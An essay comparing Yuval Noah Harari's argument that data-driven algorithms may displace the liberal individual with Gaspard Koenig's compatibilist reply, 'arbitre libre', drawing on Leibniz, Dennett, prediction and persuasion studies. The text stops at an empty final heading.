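# Gaspard Koenig's reply to Yuval Noah Harari on dataism and the individual

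## Harari's argument that algorithms may displace the liberal individual

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Homo Deus* (2016) that computer algorithms with enough data about people may take over the authority that liberal societies give to individual choice. The French liberal philosopher Gaspard Koenig, who answered Harari in *La fin de l'individu* (2019) ("The End of the Individual"), thinks the danger is real but avoidable. Their dispute is partly about whether people choose freely, and partly about what happens to elections, markets and courts if they do not, or if they stop believing that they do.

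Harari teaches at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He trained as a medieval and military historian, then turned to the history of humanity as a whole with the worldwide bestseller *Sapiens* and its sequel, *Homo Deus*. Koenig founded the think tank GenerationLibre in 2013. Ungern Sternberg (2021), in *Gaspard Kœnig, La fin de l'individu*, describes him as a classical liberal who is wary of artificial intelligence because he thinks it endangers free will.

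To find out whether Harari was right, Koenig spent part of 2019 travelling from Cambridge and Oxford across the United States to Shanghai, Beijing, Tel Aviv, Copenhagen and Paris. He conducted 125 interviews with researchers, investors, officials and artists. The people he met included Harari, according to Enjalbert (2019), who reviewed the book for *Philosophie Magazine*. Koenig later told the sociologist Ivan Napreenko, in *ChatGPT — the Antonym of Wikipedia*, that he had started with Harari's ideas about free will and its disappearance and tried to rethink them before asking what followed for public policy. Enjalbert quotes Koenig, a liberal, as saying that free will has underpinned Western societies since the Enlightenment and justifies individual rights, markets, the vote and criminal justice.

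### Who has the last word

Harari leads up to his argument about algorithms with a short history of authority, in a talk that the Carnegie Council published as *Homo Deus* (2017). In medieval Europe, people looked to God to learn who should rule and how to live, which in practice meant scripture and priests. Over the last two or three centuries, humanism took over, which Harari defines as the belief that human feelings and choices are the highest source of meaning and authority. Voters decide who governs, and customers decide whether a car is any good. A humanist sees nothing wrong with two men loving each other if they harm nobody, whatever the Bible says. Teachers in humanist schools say they want their pupils, above all, to think for themselves.

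These arrangements assume a liberal subject who has one self, knows it better than anyone else can, and is responsible for their choices. Harari argues that biology is undermining this picture, and that computing will give the damage practical consequences.

### From organisms to algorithms

Harari starts from the claim that organisms are algorithms. *The Value of Consciousness and Free Will in a Technological Dystopia* (McCay, 2018) quotes his book's definition of an algorithm as a methodical set of steps for making calculations, resolving problems and reaching decisions. A vending machine follows an algorithm when it makes a cup of coffee. Harari considers the customer a vastly more complex algorithm, which works through sensations, emotions and thoughts instead of gears and circuits.

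In *The rise of the useless class*, an extract from the book, Harari (2017) argues that a calculation does not depend on the material of the calculator. Two beads plus two beads make four on either a wooden or a plastic abacus. He therefore expects that algorithms running on silicon could in time equal or outdo whatever the ones in living bodies can do.

Harari's inference depends on its premise, which he credits to "the life sciences" as though biologists had settled it. *A Big History of the Future*, a review in the Sydney Review of Books, says its reviewer knew of nobody else who had drawn that conclusion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that *evolution* works like an algorithm, which is a different claim. The reviewer goes too far, since psychologists and philosophers have described thinking as computation for decades, but the theory is contested and is not a laboratory finding.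 The review in Inference (2018) objects that an engineer can move an algorithm from one machine to another, while nobody can feel somebody else's stubbed toe. Harari could fairly answer that his argument requires a machine to do what emotions do in steering decisions, and does not depend on how emotions feel.

Harari next attacks free will, in the sense of a power to choose that is neither settled by earlier causes nor a matter of chance. His argument does not depend on determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including choices. He allows that some events may be random, but a random event in the brain is no more a free choice than a caused one. In the words that Inference quotes, determinism and randomness "have divided the entire cake between them", which leaves no room for free will. McCay points out that this argument rules out, at most, what philosophers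 call libertarian free will (unrelated to the political movement). Many philosophers think that praise and blame require something less, and the argument does not apply to their view.

Harari argues that if a desire has causes, whoever controls the causes can control the desire, using drugs, genetic engineering or direct stimulation of the brain. Experimenters have already put electrodes in the reward centres of rats' brains and steered the animals through mazes and up ladders. Harari remarked in 2017 on the podcast of the investment firm a16z that the rat has no idea anyone is steering it and just wants to climb.

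The liberal subject also needs a single self to consult, and Harari denies that there is one. "Individual" means something that cannot be divided, but he told a16z that people who look inward find conflicting voices, none of them the authentic one. In *Homo Deus* he describes a woman named Sally, who tried electrical brain stimulation and found that her self-doubt went quiet. For weeks afterwards she wanted to put the electrodes back on, and she began to wonder who she was without those bitter voices and where they had come from. Harari argues that what people take for a self is a story the mind keeps telling, made from the few experiences it keeps and scraps of films, novels and daydreams. He expects the individual to break up from inside rather than be crushed by an outside power, as twentieth-century liberals feared.

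### What computing adds

People could accept all of this and carry on voting. Harari recognises this, which makes his argument stronger than the usual attack on free will. In *Homo Deus*, he writes that liberalism is threatened much more by concrete technologies that make no allowance for free will than by the philosophical idea that free individuals do not exist. In *A Future Without Free Will*, a passage from his 2018 book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* that appeared in Luckbox, he explains that "follow your heart" was sound advice while no outsider could see into a person's mind. Even if the heart was not free, the priest and the party official knew less about the person than the person did. The advice stops being sound once somebody else knows more.

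Two developments could bring that about. One is the separation of intelligence, the ability to solve problems, from consciousness, the ability to feel. Until now the two have gone together in human beings. As Harari saw it in 2016, computers had made immense advances in intelligence over half a century and none in consciousness, and employers and armies mostly pay for intelligence. A machine also does not have to match every human ability to replace a worker. A hunter-gatherer had to shape spear points, find edible mushrooms and coordinate a mammoth hunt, while a taxi driver or a cardiologist does much narrower work and is therefore far easier to replace.

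McCay counters this with the work of David Hodgson, an Australian judge and philosopher. Hodgson held that people often weigh different kinds of reasons that no rule can rank, such as a promise to help a friend against dinner with someone attractive, and that doing so takes a conscious mind. If he was right, some human judgement would keep its economic value. McCay presents this as a serious possibility and does not defend Hodgson's theory. That outcome also depends on machines being unable to reach equally useful verdicts some other way.

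The other development is an outside algorithm that "knows" people better than they know themselves. The argument requires only that the algorithm be better at predicting what a person will feel, choose and later regret. Harari's favourite example is reading a book. Amazon's Kindle reader already records which pages a person reads slowly and where he or she gives up. With face recognition, Amazon could also tell when the reader laughs or gets bored. With sensors on or inside the body, which Harari expected in 2017 to be possible within five to ten years, it could record how every sentence affects the reader's blood pressure. The reader will forget most of *War and Peace*, but Amazon will have the complete record and could use it to advise on what to study, whom to date and how to vote.

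Such an algorithm only has to make better decisions than the average person, and Harari thinks this is a low bar, given how people choose their careers and spouses. Drivers have already been through a small version of this process. A driver's instinct at a junction is to turn right, but Google Maps recommends left. The driver turns right, gets stuck in traffic, and next time follows the app without being forced to. At least intellectually, Harari worried less about manipulation than about the chance that the service would work as advertised. He told a16z that having somebody else make all your decisions, and make them well, would be "like being a baby forever". In Noema's interview *Human History 'Will End When Men Become Gods'*, he predicted that health would overcome most people's remaining reluctance, since they would give up privacy for a system that catches the first cancer cell.

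An algorithm can hold authority without deserving it. A bank, for example, may refuse a loan on an algorithm's recommendation that its staff cannot explain. Harari conceded to Noema that the supremacy of algorithms may turn out to be one more myth that people will nevertheless believe and act on. His forecast is therefore hard to refute by philosophy alone. A proof that humans are more than algorithms might show limits on what computers could do, as he admits in the book, but it would not stop people from deferring to them.

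### Three ways for liberalism to fail

*Homo Deus* describes three ways algorithms could displace the liberal individual. In one, most people lose their economic and military usefulness. Harari thinks nineteenth- and twentieth-century states, including dictatorships, built schools and hospitals for the masses largely because they needed soldiers and workers. Armies have since moved to small professional forces and drones. If the civilian economy also comes to need far fewer people, governments lose a reason to look after their populations, and a "useless class" without economic value will have little political power. Harari relies on a 2013 estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk from automation. He worries less about Sweden, which has a well-established welfare state, than about Nigeria or Bangladesh.

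Humans might instead remain useful collectively while their individual choices stop mattering. People would still work, buy and fall in love, but a network of algorithms would manage them, and they would no longer think of themselves as running their own lives. This version is the most relevant to free choice, and it can happen in a rich country with full employment.

Alternatively, only a small elite with upgraded bodies and brains might remain valuable to the system. Kings were wrong to imagine that they were abler than peasants, but biotechnology could make this elite abler than everyone else. Harari thinks such a biological gap would be almost impossible to close once it had opened.

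### The data religion, and whether Harari belongs to it

Dataism is Harari's name for a creed that would justify the new order as humanism justified the old one. According to the definition Miessler quotes, dataists hold that the universe consists of data flows and that a thing's worth is its contribution to data processing. They therefore see Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, a stock-market bubble and a flu virus as three patterns of data that can be analysed with the same tools. They also see humanity as a single data-processing system in which people serve as the chips. Their duty is to connect everything to the network, including people who would rather stay out, and the worst sin is to block the flow of data. In the abstract of his Cambridge lecture *The Rise of Data Religion*, Harari (2016) wrote that once authority shifts to algorithms, elections and free markets will be as obsolete as "rain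 dances and flint knives".

Harari's account is vivid enough that some readers take him for a believer in dataism. Bentz (2025), in *Homo Deus as Utopian Myth*, treats him as the prophet of a new transhumanist faith. According to a French review of Koenig's book, *Vive l'arbitre libre* in Le Quotidien du Médecin, Harari condemns the autonomous individual to disappear. The text of *Homo Deus* does not support either reading as it stands. Harari attributes dataism to Silicon Valley's "prophets", and near the end he calls a critical examination of the dogma the century's greatest scientific challenge and an urgent political project. He told Noema that he was not calling dataism good. In his closing pages, which Bentz quotes, he presents his scenarios as "possibilities rather than prophecies" and invites readers who dislike them to think and behave in ways that will prevent them.

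He gave his reason in the talk at the Carnegie Council. Communist dictatorships, fascist regimes and liberal democracies all used the same trains and electricity. At night South Korea is bright and North Korea is dark because the two countries made different choices with the same technology. He did, however, regard technical progress itself as unstoppable.

Still, the disclaimer covers less than it seems to. Harari distances himself from dataism, but he denies free will in his own voice, presenting this as a scientific finding, and he calls the hope of a permanent human advantage over algorithms wishful thinking. When Noema's interviewer suggested that the success of such a project would destroy human autonomy and dignity, Harari called it an open question and added, "But maybe not." Publishers Weekly observes in its review of *Homo Deus* that he disclaims prediction and then builds a strong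 case for one very specific outcome.

Harari ends the book with three questions. The first is whether organisms are really just algorithms and life just data processing, which reopens the premise he started from. The second is whether intelligence or consciousness is worth more. The third is what will happen to society, politics and daily life when unconscious but highly intelligent algorithms know us better than we know ourselves. In that last question, "if" would have suited his disclaimer better than "when".

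## What Koenig accepts in Harari's diagnosis

Of Harari's three ways for liberalism to fail, Koenig mostly accepts the one in which people stay useful but software makes more and more of their choices. In his October 2023 interview with Napreenko, he dismissed a malevolent superintelligence and mass unemployment as spectres. Tournier (2020), in *Intelligence artificielle Sommes-nous encore libres ?*, an article for the French weekly La Vie, reports that Koenig worries less about engineers who hope to make humans immortal than about machines that make decisions for people. According to SKEMA Business School's *Conference of Gaspard Koenig* (2020), the notice for a talk he gave in Paris, he already sees people blindly following recommendations when they pick a film or use a map, and he thinks the habit erodes their critical judgement.

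Koenig's reasons for setting the other dangers aside are weaker than the worry itself. He told Napreenko that a machine only imitates thinking by correlating the results of human work, and that it needs millions of pictures to recognise a cat, while a child needs one. On jobs, he argues that chess is more popular than ever, though machines beat people at it long ago. But people play chess because they enjoy it, whereas an employer pays for the result. A machine can also do a job without learning the way a child does, which was Harari's point when he separated intelligence from consciousness. These objections don't damage Koenig's main argument, which depends only on people finding software convenient.

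Koenig also accepts a modest version of Harari's idea of an upgraded elite. He expects that a class of people who read and study will survive, and he fears a widening gap between them and people whom algorithms have manipulated since childhood.

### The turnstile society

Koenig calls the result a turnstile society. As Enjalbert describes it, people pass through one turnstile after another, dazed by comfort and efficiency, and at each they give up a choice, such as whom to hire, whom to marry or what sentence to pass. No single step seems like surrender. Harari noticed the same pattern, writing in a passage from *Homo Deus* quoted in LitCharts' *Yuval Noah Harari Character Analysis* that millions of people decide every day to give their smartphones a bit more control over their lives.

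Koenig devotes a chapter to how doubting free will became respectable. In Ungern Sternberg's summary, this began in the sciences, as psychology, economics and neuroscience each weakened the idea. In the best-known work of this kind, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently, and the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet recorded brain activity that began before his subjects reported deciding to move a hand.

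If people are this easy to influence, somebody can influence them for their own good. That is the idea behind the nudge, which steers people by arranging their options without forbidding any. An employer who enrols all staff in a pension plan and lets them opt out will have more savers than one who waits for them to sign up. Defenders of nudging add that somebody has to arrange the options anyway and may as well do it helpfully. According to Ungern Sternberg, Koenig complains that people slid from believing that humans *can* be steered to believing that they *should* be.

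Businesses then used AI to do this at scale. Tournier's example of a commercial nudge is a hotel website's notice that only one room is left, which makes customers book faster. Music services such as Deezer and Spotify study what each subscriber plays and suggest more of it. Tournier also cites the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, who thinks George Orwell got surveillance wrong, because people now submit to it willingly and even with pleasure. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) also links nudging to AI, treating the nudge as an early version of the tempting idea that an AI could look after people's well-being in a broadly liberal spirit without their losing anything worth having in autonomy.

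Harari's own experience provides a good argument for the other side. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, he says that AI would have let him discover his homosexuality earlier and spared him a good deal of torment. The reviewer replies that algorithms eliminate chance, which people need if they are not to repeat themselves, and that the comfort of recommendations replaces deliberation, or what Koenig calls *arbitre libre* (free judgement). This reply offers little to an unhappy teenager, since an algorithm that tells him a truth about himself gives him more to deliberate with. Koenig's argument is much stronger against an algorithm that picks someone's partner, which leaves that person less to deliberate about, although the same company could offer both services from the same data.

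### Two meanings of "dividual"

Koenig borrows the word "dividual" from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. Enjalbert quotes his definition of a dividual as a person broken down into as many digital coordinates as there are systems with an interest in them. A bank has a credit score, an insurer has a driving record and a streaming service has a list of songs, and none of them needs the whole person.

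In *Homo Deus*, Harari uses "dividual" in a different sense, to describe a biological fact. In his view, humans lacked "a single inner voice or a single self", in words that Inference quotes, long before databases existed. Koenig sees division as something that companies and governments do to people.

If Harari is right, data profiles only show that the individual never had any unity, so there is nothing to protect. Koenig thinks there is a unity to lose, in which case laws or habits might preserve it. But he accepts much of the science that Harari relies on, so he has to explain where that unity comes from if nature does not supply it.

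### The ladder and the route

Koenig gave Napreenko an example of what he thinks AI steers people towards. Five people stand on the fifth rung of a ten-rung ladder. Four of them can move up to rung seven if the other one drops to rung three. The move raises the average height from 5 to (4 × 7 + 3) / 5 = 6.2, so a system that maximises the average will make it, leaving one person worse off. It would do so even if that person fell to the bottom rung, since the average would still rise to 5.8.

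This is utilitarian reasoning, in which only the total welfare matters, not who gets what. Other rules would forbid the move. One is that nobody may end up worse off. Another is to raise the lowest position as far as possible, and here it falls from five to three.

Koenig applies the example to satellite navigation. He says the route on the screen serves traffic as a whole, so it is not necessarily the best one for the driver. He gives no evidence that any navigation company works this way, but the conflict he describes is real. Suppose 60 drivers can choose between a long road that always takes 60 minutes and a short road that takes one minute for every car on it. If they all take the short road, they all need 60 minutes. If a coordinator sends half of them each way, 30 drivers get home in 30 minutes and the other 30 in 60, for an average of 45. Any driver on the long road could switch and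 arrive in 31 minutes, so the system works only as long as most of them do not know this or do not act on it.

Harari worried more about a service that always served its users well, whereas Koenig suspects that the service also serves someone else. The example also comes close to Harari's prediction that the system will value humans collectively but not as unique individuals. On the ladder, the person who falls counts for one fifth of the average, and the calculation includes nothing else about that person.

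The road example is less harsh than the ladder example, though, because no driver does worse under coordination than in the traffic jam. If the coordinator picks different drivers for the long road every day, each averages 45 minutes and has good reason to join. Similarly, if five people draw lots for the bad place on the ladder, each can expect an average position of 6.2. So Koenig cannot object only that one person is sacrificed. He also needs to say that the same people keep losing, or that nobody asked them.

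Antje von Ungern Sternberg, a law professor and a director of the Institute for Law and Digitalisation at the University of Trier, challenges Koenig on this point, though she calls his book the most stimulating she has read on its subject. She asks whether his quarrel is really with utilitarianism. She agrees that utilitarian thinking underlies many AI applications, but argues that AI does not have to be utilitarian. A dictator can use AI for his own ends, and she hopes free people can use it for theirs.

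Koenig has more or less conceded this. He told Napreenko that technology is neutral and that only particular commercial uses of it carry an ideology. If so, he should not have spoken in the same interview of a good decision "from an AI standpoint". Somebody chose the average as the target, and a programmer could replace it with one that protects the person on rung three.

Her objection works against the ladder but not against the turnstile. An assistant that served only its owner and always found the owner's fastest road would not be utilitarian in the ladder's sense, since it would never trade one person off against another. Its owner would still stop choosing routes, and in time might become unable to. Koenig's argument about convenience is therefore better than his argument about sacrifice.

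### Art without artists, science without causality

In the 1830s Alexis de Tocqueville went to the United States and described what democracy did to one institution after another. Koenig attempts the same for AI. Ungern Sternberg lists what he predicts or fears if free will goes:

- art without artists or any creative act
- science without causality
- an economy without a market, because an algorithm allocates resources
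- law without responsible persons
- a society without prejudices and traditions
- rights without democracy, whose slow procedures Silicon Valley despises
- philosophy without a subject and theology without God

Enjalbert adds that the people in Silicon Valley who are undermining the foundations of liberal society are also among liberalism's loudest defenders, an irony that Koenig, as a liberal, feels keenly.

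Some of the items are more convincing than others. Tournier reports that algorithms for settling small disputes had learned racist and sexist biases from past examples, so algorithms do not seem to lead automatically to a society without prejudice. The items on science and law need closer examination.

Koenig fears that once the correlations AI finds predict well enough, nobody in science will bother with theories. Finding correlations was a fair description of most machine learning in 2019, but it does not describe what AI has since done in mathematics. AI systems now solve major open problems and produce proofs that a computer can check line by line. Unlike a correlation, a proof lets a patient reader see why the result holds, because each step follows from earlier ones.

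Koenig's fear has nevertheless returned in another form. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accept that AI can solve major problems, but they write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had usually found new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years until students could learn them. The medallists object that solutions that arrive in a rush, without a proper write-up, skip this process. Cédric Villani, whom Koenig interviewed for his book, is one of the signatories.

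Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees. He argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the idea of mathematical understanding has always changed, and that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He adds that a "village of mathematicians" may have to interpret what an AI produces, as it does with human work. Nguyen may be right that mathematicians *can* do this, but the medallists worry about whether enough of them will want to. Mathematics is an imperfect test of Koenig's prediction because it does not deal with causes. Still, it suggests that he blamed the wrong thing, since science can become less able to explain even when the machine reasons perfectly well.

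Koenig argues that automatic enforcement makes respect for the law unnecessary. A driver who keeps to the speed limit chooses to obey, and a judge can hold a driver who breaks it responsible. If the car cannot exceed the limit, the driver can neither break it nor choose to obey it. Most people would accept this for speeding because it would save lives, but it is harder to accept for unjust laws, which have often fallen after people openly disobeyed them. Enjalbert also quotes Koenig raising a deeper problem, which is how anyone can be free and responsible if thought is merely the product of forces beyond it. A court that took this problem seriously would have trouble convicting anyone, even where enforcement is not automatic.

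### How well machines predict and steer people

Harari and Koenig both assume that machines can learn enough about individuals to predict and steer them. In *Homo Deus*, Harari relied on a Facebook study by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell (2015). Their 86,220 volunteers filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire, and a statistical model predicted the scores from the pages each volunteer had "liked". The predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, compared with 0.49 for judgements by the volunteers' friends. The model needed ten Likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 to beat a relative and 300 to beat a spouse.

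These results are impressive, but they cannot show that an algorithm knows people better than they know themselves. The study judged the model against the volunteers' own answers, so the model could at best have matched them.

The evidence since then comes mostly from language models. It appeared after both men's books, so neither relied on it. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their lives and opinions. They then gave a language model each person's transcript and survey answers and asked it to predict that person's replies to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. In the revised version of the paper, the accuracy was as follows:

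| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The simulations thus closed about two thirds of the gap between guesses based on demographics and people's own consistency. An earlier version of this research became known for an accuracy of 85 percent, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this meant 85 percent of people's own consistency, not 85 percent of answers correct. For Koenig's purposes, the more striking result is that the model needed little material. When Park and colleagues removed four fifths of each interview, accuracy with the interview alone fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

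The model did much worse at predicting what people do. The participants also played five economic games with real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The interviews and surveys did not help predict these choices, and predicting the average choice for everyone worked about as well. The simulated people behaved too much like textbook maximisers of their own earnings. Markets and elections depend on choices, so this failure matters more than a few points on an opinion survey.

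Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies comparing people with their twins on 164 measures, from attitudes to hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. The correlation between person and twin averaged about 0.20. Twins were no more accurate than simulations given only 14 demographic facts, though they were somewhat better at ranking people relative to one another (0.20 against 0.145). These results probably differ from those of Park and colleagues partly because of the questions. Park and colleagues asked about politics, religion and family, which a life story covers well, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately used unfamiliar material.

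Neither team tested the algorithm Harari has in mind, which reads a person's pulse as well as their answers. In the tests they did run, people were still better guides to themselves than any machine was.

The evidence is mixed on whether knowing about people makes it easier to steer them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites work in which messages tailored to people's personalities or values beat generic ones, and an experiment in which the language model GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had demographic facts about its opponent. By contrast, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes a study of 77,000 people in which personalisation did not help. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 found that tailoring political arguments mattered little compared with the size of the model, its training and the rhetorical strategy it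 followed. Good arguments seem to persuade most people even when they are not based on a psychological profile.

Hidden influence looks weaker than open argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation with an AI moved people's views on universal basic income by 0.36 standard deviations against their initial position, or about half a point on a five-point scale. Eight weeks of covert persuasion during other chatbot conversations had about a tenth of that effect. This is reassuring about one version of Koenig's fear, that soft, unnoticed pressure reshapes what people believe.

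It is less reassuring about the turnstile, because a driver can follow the line on a map without forming a new opinion. *Tailored to you* describes a study in which users preferred answers from models trained on their own preferences to answers from ordinary models. A company can therefore gain from personalisation without changing anyone's mind, since customers who like the answers have a reason to come back.

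## How Koenig defends individual choice while accepting that choices have causes

Koenig argues that people can own their choices, and answer for them, even if every choice has causes. He does not try to prove that people have the kind of free will Harari attacks, which, according to Enjalbert, he gives up as too ambitious.

In the introduction to *Das Ende des Individuums*, the 2021 German edition of his book, Koenig writes that perhaps not every unforced act is free. This is a large concession for a classical liberal. Liberals have usually counted a choice as free when nobody forced it, which makes a customer who accepts a recommendation as free as one who ignores it. Koenig asks how the customer can always be right if an algorithm produced the customer's motives. He compares the present to the years after the 1929 crash, when liberals had to give up pure laissez-faire and admit that markets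 need some regulation.

### From *libre arbitre* to *arbitre libre*

The French term for free will is *libre arbitre*. Koenig reverses it to *arbitre libre*, which, in Enjalbert's account, puts the weight on the judging rather than on the freedom. In French an *arbitre* is also a referee, who does not decide what the players do but does rule on it. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. Every choice has causes, including genes, upbringing and now algorithms.
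2. A person can find out what some of those causes are.
3. The person can then approve of a cause and let it work, or take steps against it.
4. A choice that someone has examined in this way is that person's own, even though the examining had causes too.
5. People who can do this can answer for their actions, so individual rights, votes and criminal courts still make sense.

Koenig's defense of individual choice relies mainly on the claim that examining a choice makes it one's own. He draws on the philosophers Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and Daniel Dennett to support this claim.

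Leibniz held that everything has a sufficient reason, including human choices. In an old philosophical story, a donkey starves between two equal piles of hay because nothing tips it either way. Leibniz replied, in a passage quoted by Bouveresse (2010), that something in the donkey or around it will always send it to one side, even if nobody can see what. He also wrote that people are free to the extent that they act, and subject to outside things to the extent that those things act on them. In both cases something determines them, whether it is inside or outside them.

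Koenig quotes Leibniz as saying that the connection between causes and effects, far from creating an unbearable fatality, provides the means of lifting it. Medicine can affect whether a patient lives, so a fatalist is wrong to think the outcome will be the same whatever the doctor does. Similarly, someone who reliably loses an hour after a notification at breakfast can prevent this by switching notifications off the night before. Such precautions could not work if behaviour had no causes.

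Leibniz is a slightly odd ally for Koenig, because Koenig also credits him with being the first to imagine artificial intelligence, as a machine that would settle philosophers' quarrels by calculation.

### What Dennett adds

Dennett, an American philosopher, spent four decades defending compatibilism, the view that people can choose freely and be responsible for their choices even if those choices have causes. Parent (2025), in *Le libre arbitre de Daniel C. Dennett, un libre arbitre véritable ?*, quotes the best-known argument against it, which Peter van Inwagen published in 1983. Van Inwagen argues that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Since neither is up to us, our acts are not up to us either.

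Dennett answers in *Elbow Room* (1984) and *Freedom Evolves* (2003) that this argument treats causes as if they were controllers. A controller has a goal, keeps track of what it controls and corrects it when it strays, as a pilot does with a plane. The remote past has no goals and doesn't track or correct anyone. Determinism also doesn't make everything unavoidable. Someone who sees a brick coming and ducks has avoided the brick, even though the causes of the ducking go back to the first living things.

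Humans are unusually good at avoiding things because they can notice their own patterns and change them. Dennett contrasts them with a digger wasp called *Sphex*, which drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, checks inside, and comes back out for the cricket. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back and checks the burrow again. One wasp supposedly did this forty times. Real wasps seem to be less rigid than the story suggests, but it still illustrates the contrast, because a person stuck in such a loop would sooner or later notice it. Dennett considers this ability to notice and revise a large part of the free will worth wanting.

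It is also close to what Koenig calls the "reflexivity of intention", in a passage that Enjalbert quotes. But Dennett's distinction between causes and controllers may be even more useful to Koenig. It gives the compatibilist a reply to sceptics who say that algorithms change nothing because choices have always had causes. The compatibilist can say that nature is not trying to get anybody to do anything, whereas a company with a recommendation system has a goal, watches its customers and adjusts what it shows them. Somebody who accepts this can believe that choices have physical causes and still worry about Amazon's influence on them.

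Dennett also offers a way to deal with Harari's claim that the self is only a story the mind tells. He more or less agrees with the description. In Parent's phrase, Dennett sees the self as a "centre of narrative gravity". A car's centre of gravity is not a part that a mechanic could find by taking the car apart, but an engineer who ignores it may build a car that rolls over. Similarly, a self could be a story and still make promises and take the blame for breaking them. On this view, people build and maintain their own unity, which would explain how Koenig can accept the neuroscience and still think that there is something to lose.

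Parent reports that critics have accused Dennett of changing the subject. The American biologist Jerry Coyne, who denies free will, dismisses compatibilism as "semantic tricks" in *Is belief in free will dangerous?* (2018), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True. Koenig is less open to this criticism because he changed the name openly, but he still has to show that the new idea can serve the same purpose as the old one.

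*Arbitre libre* can probably justify holding people to contracts, because courts ask whether the people who signed understood the terms and whether anyone deceived them, not whether their signatures had causes. Punishment is harder to justify. If criminals deserve to suffer only when they could have acted differently with exactly the same past, *arbitre libre* does not justify making them suffer. It fits better with punishment that gives people a reason to act differently next time. Coyne would welcome that result, since he hopes that giving up free will would make justice kinder.

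Coyne also thinks liberalism doesn't need a theory of freedom, because one can defend it as a set of rules that trial and error has shown to produce good societies. This answer to Harari is quicker than Koenig's but easier to undermine. If algorithms ever produced better results than voters and customers, a liberal who had argued only from results would have to let the algorithms decide. Koenig can refuse because he values making choices as well as their outcomes.

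### Detours, book lists and silent phones

Enjalbert gives two examples of *arbitre libre* in practice. A person can take a detour, such as a more scenic road, instead of the route an algorithm has optimised, or a reader can decide which list of books a shop should base its suggestions on.

The book list explains Koenig's idea better than the detour does. Taking the scenic road is not especially free, since a driver can do it out of habit, with no more judgement than one who obeys the screen. A driver who thinks it over and picks the motorway has done everything Koenig asks. With the book list, the algorithm still makes the recommendations and the reader may well buy what it suggests, but the reader has chosen what it works from. In Koenig's words, "We master the process that precedes the choice". People can therefore delegate a great deal and keep their *arbitre libre*, provided that they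 decide where an AI may operate and on what principles.

Koenig described his habits to Napreenko in 2023 as a "2.0 Stoicism". He has disabled all notifications on his phone, and he turns it off in the mornings while he writes. He doesn't use geolocation. Before going somewhere unfamiliar, he studies the route on Google Maps and tries to memorise it, so that he makes the decision himself instead of leaving it to the machine. He also recommends anonymous searches, whose results don't depend on the user's earlier searches. He happily uses AI to identify plants from their leaves, but he hates a film projector he bought that would connect only to Netflix, Google Play and YouTube, and made him sign in to Gmail before he could watch anything.

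Koenig's model is Montaigne, the sixteenth-century essayist, who wrote about the greed for news that makes people break off a conversation to open a letter. Montaigne knew he had this weakness and followed the ancient Stoics in using discipline against it.

The Stoics fit *arbitre libre* in one respect. According to *Le Second Âge de l'individu*, a book on the modern individual, they traced action to the will but did not think of the will as a faculty of free choice, a notion Koenig also gives up. But ancient ethics aimed mainly at acting well, in line with the nature of things, rather than at protecting each person's autonomy. Koenig adopts the Stoic exercises for his own purpose. The Stoic label is also a little awkward for him because his book, as Ungern Sternberg summarises it, traces Europe's suicidal hostility to technology to the Stoic tradition.

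### Would Harari have been freer if he had known sooner?

Harari has said that he realised he was gay at 21, and that AI could have told him much earlier. This is a hard case for Koenig, because it is difficult to say what the young Harari would have lost by knowing sooner.

The knowledge would have served *arbitre libre* by giving him more to deliberate with, but a system could use it in ways that replaced his judgement. If it never told him and just started showing him different films, adverts and dating profiles, it could change his life without his having examined anything. He might also treat the result as final, although it could be wrong and a fifteen-year-old has few ways of contesting it. And a company or government that knew before he did could act on the information before he could.

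Le Quotidien du Médecin answers Harari by appealing to chance, and adds that the urgent task is to protect a right to wander, to live on the margins and to dissent. These are the reviewer's words, and the review credits only the term *arbitre libre* to Koenig at this point. Koenig himself makes related points, though not about Harari's sexuality. In his introduction, he lists the freedom to rebel and the freedom to be wrong among the things that convenience may end, and he connects the second with John Stuart Mill. He also says that he often arrived in a city with half his diary empty and let his encounters fill it, a kind of aimlessness that he thinks AI would abolish.

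Chance is the weakest part of this answer. A lucky meeting is no more a person's own doing than a recommendation is, and a programmer can easily add random songs to a playlist. Chance helps *arbitre libre* only by introducing things that a profile based on past behaviour would have left out. Dissent supports the answer better, because it means that people can act against their profile without the system pushing them back towards it. Wandering can involve years of confusion and distress, which have little value in themselves, but a boy who asks when he is ready is still in a different position from one who is told without asking. Koenig's principles seem to fit best with a rule that the boy may ask, but that nobody may tell him or anyone else the answer before he does.

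### Harari's own remedy

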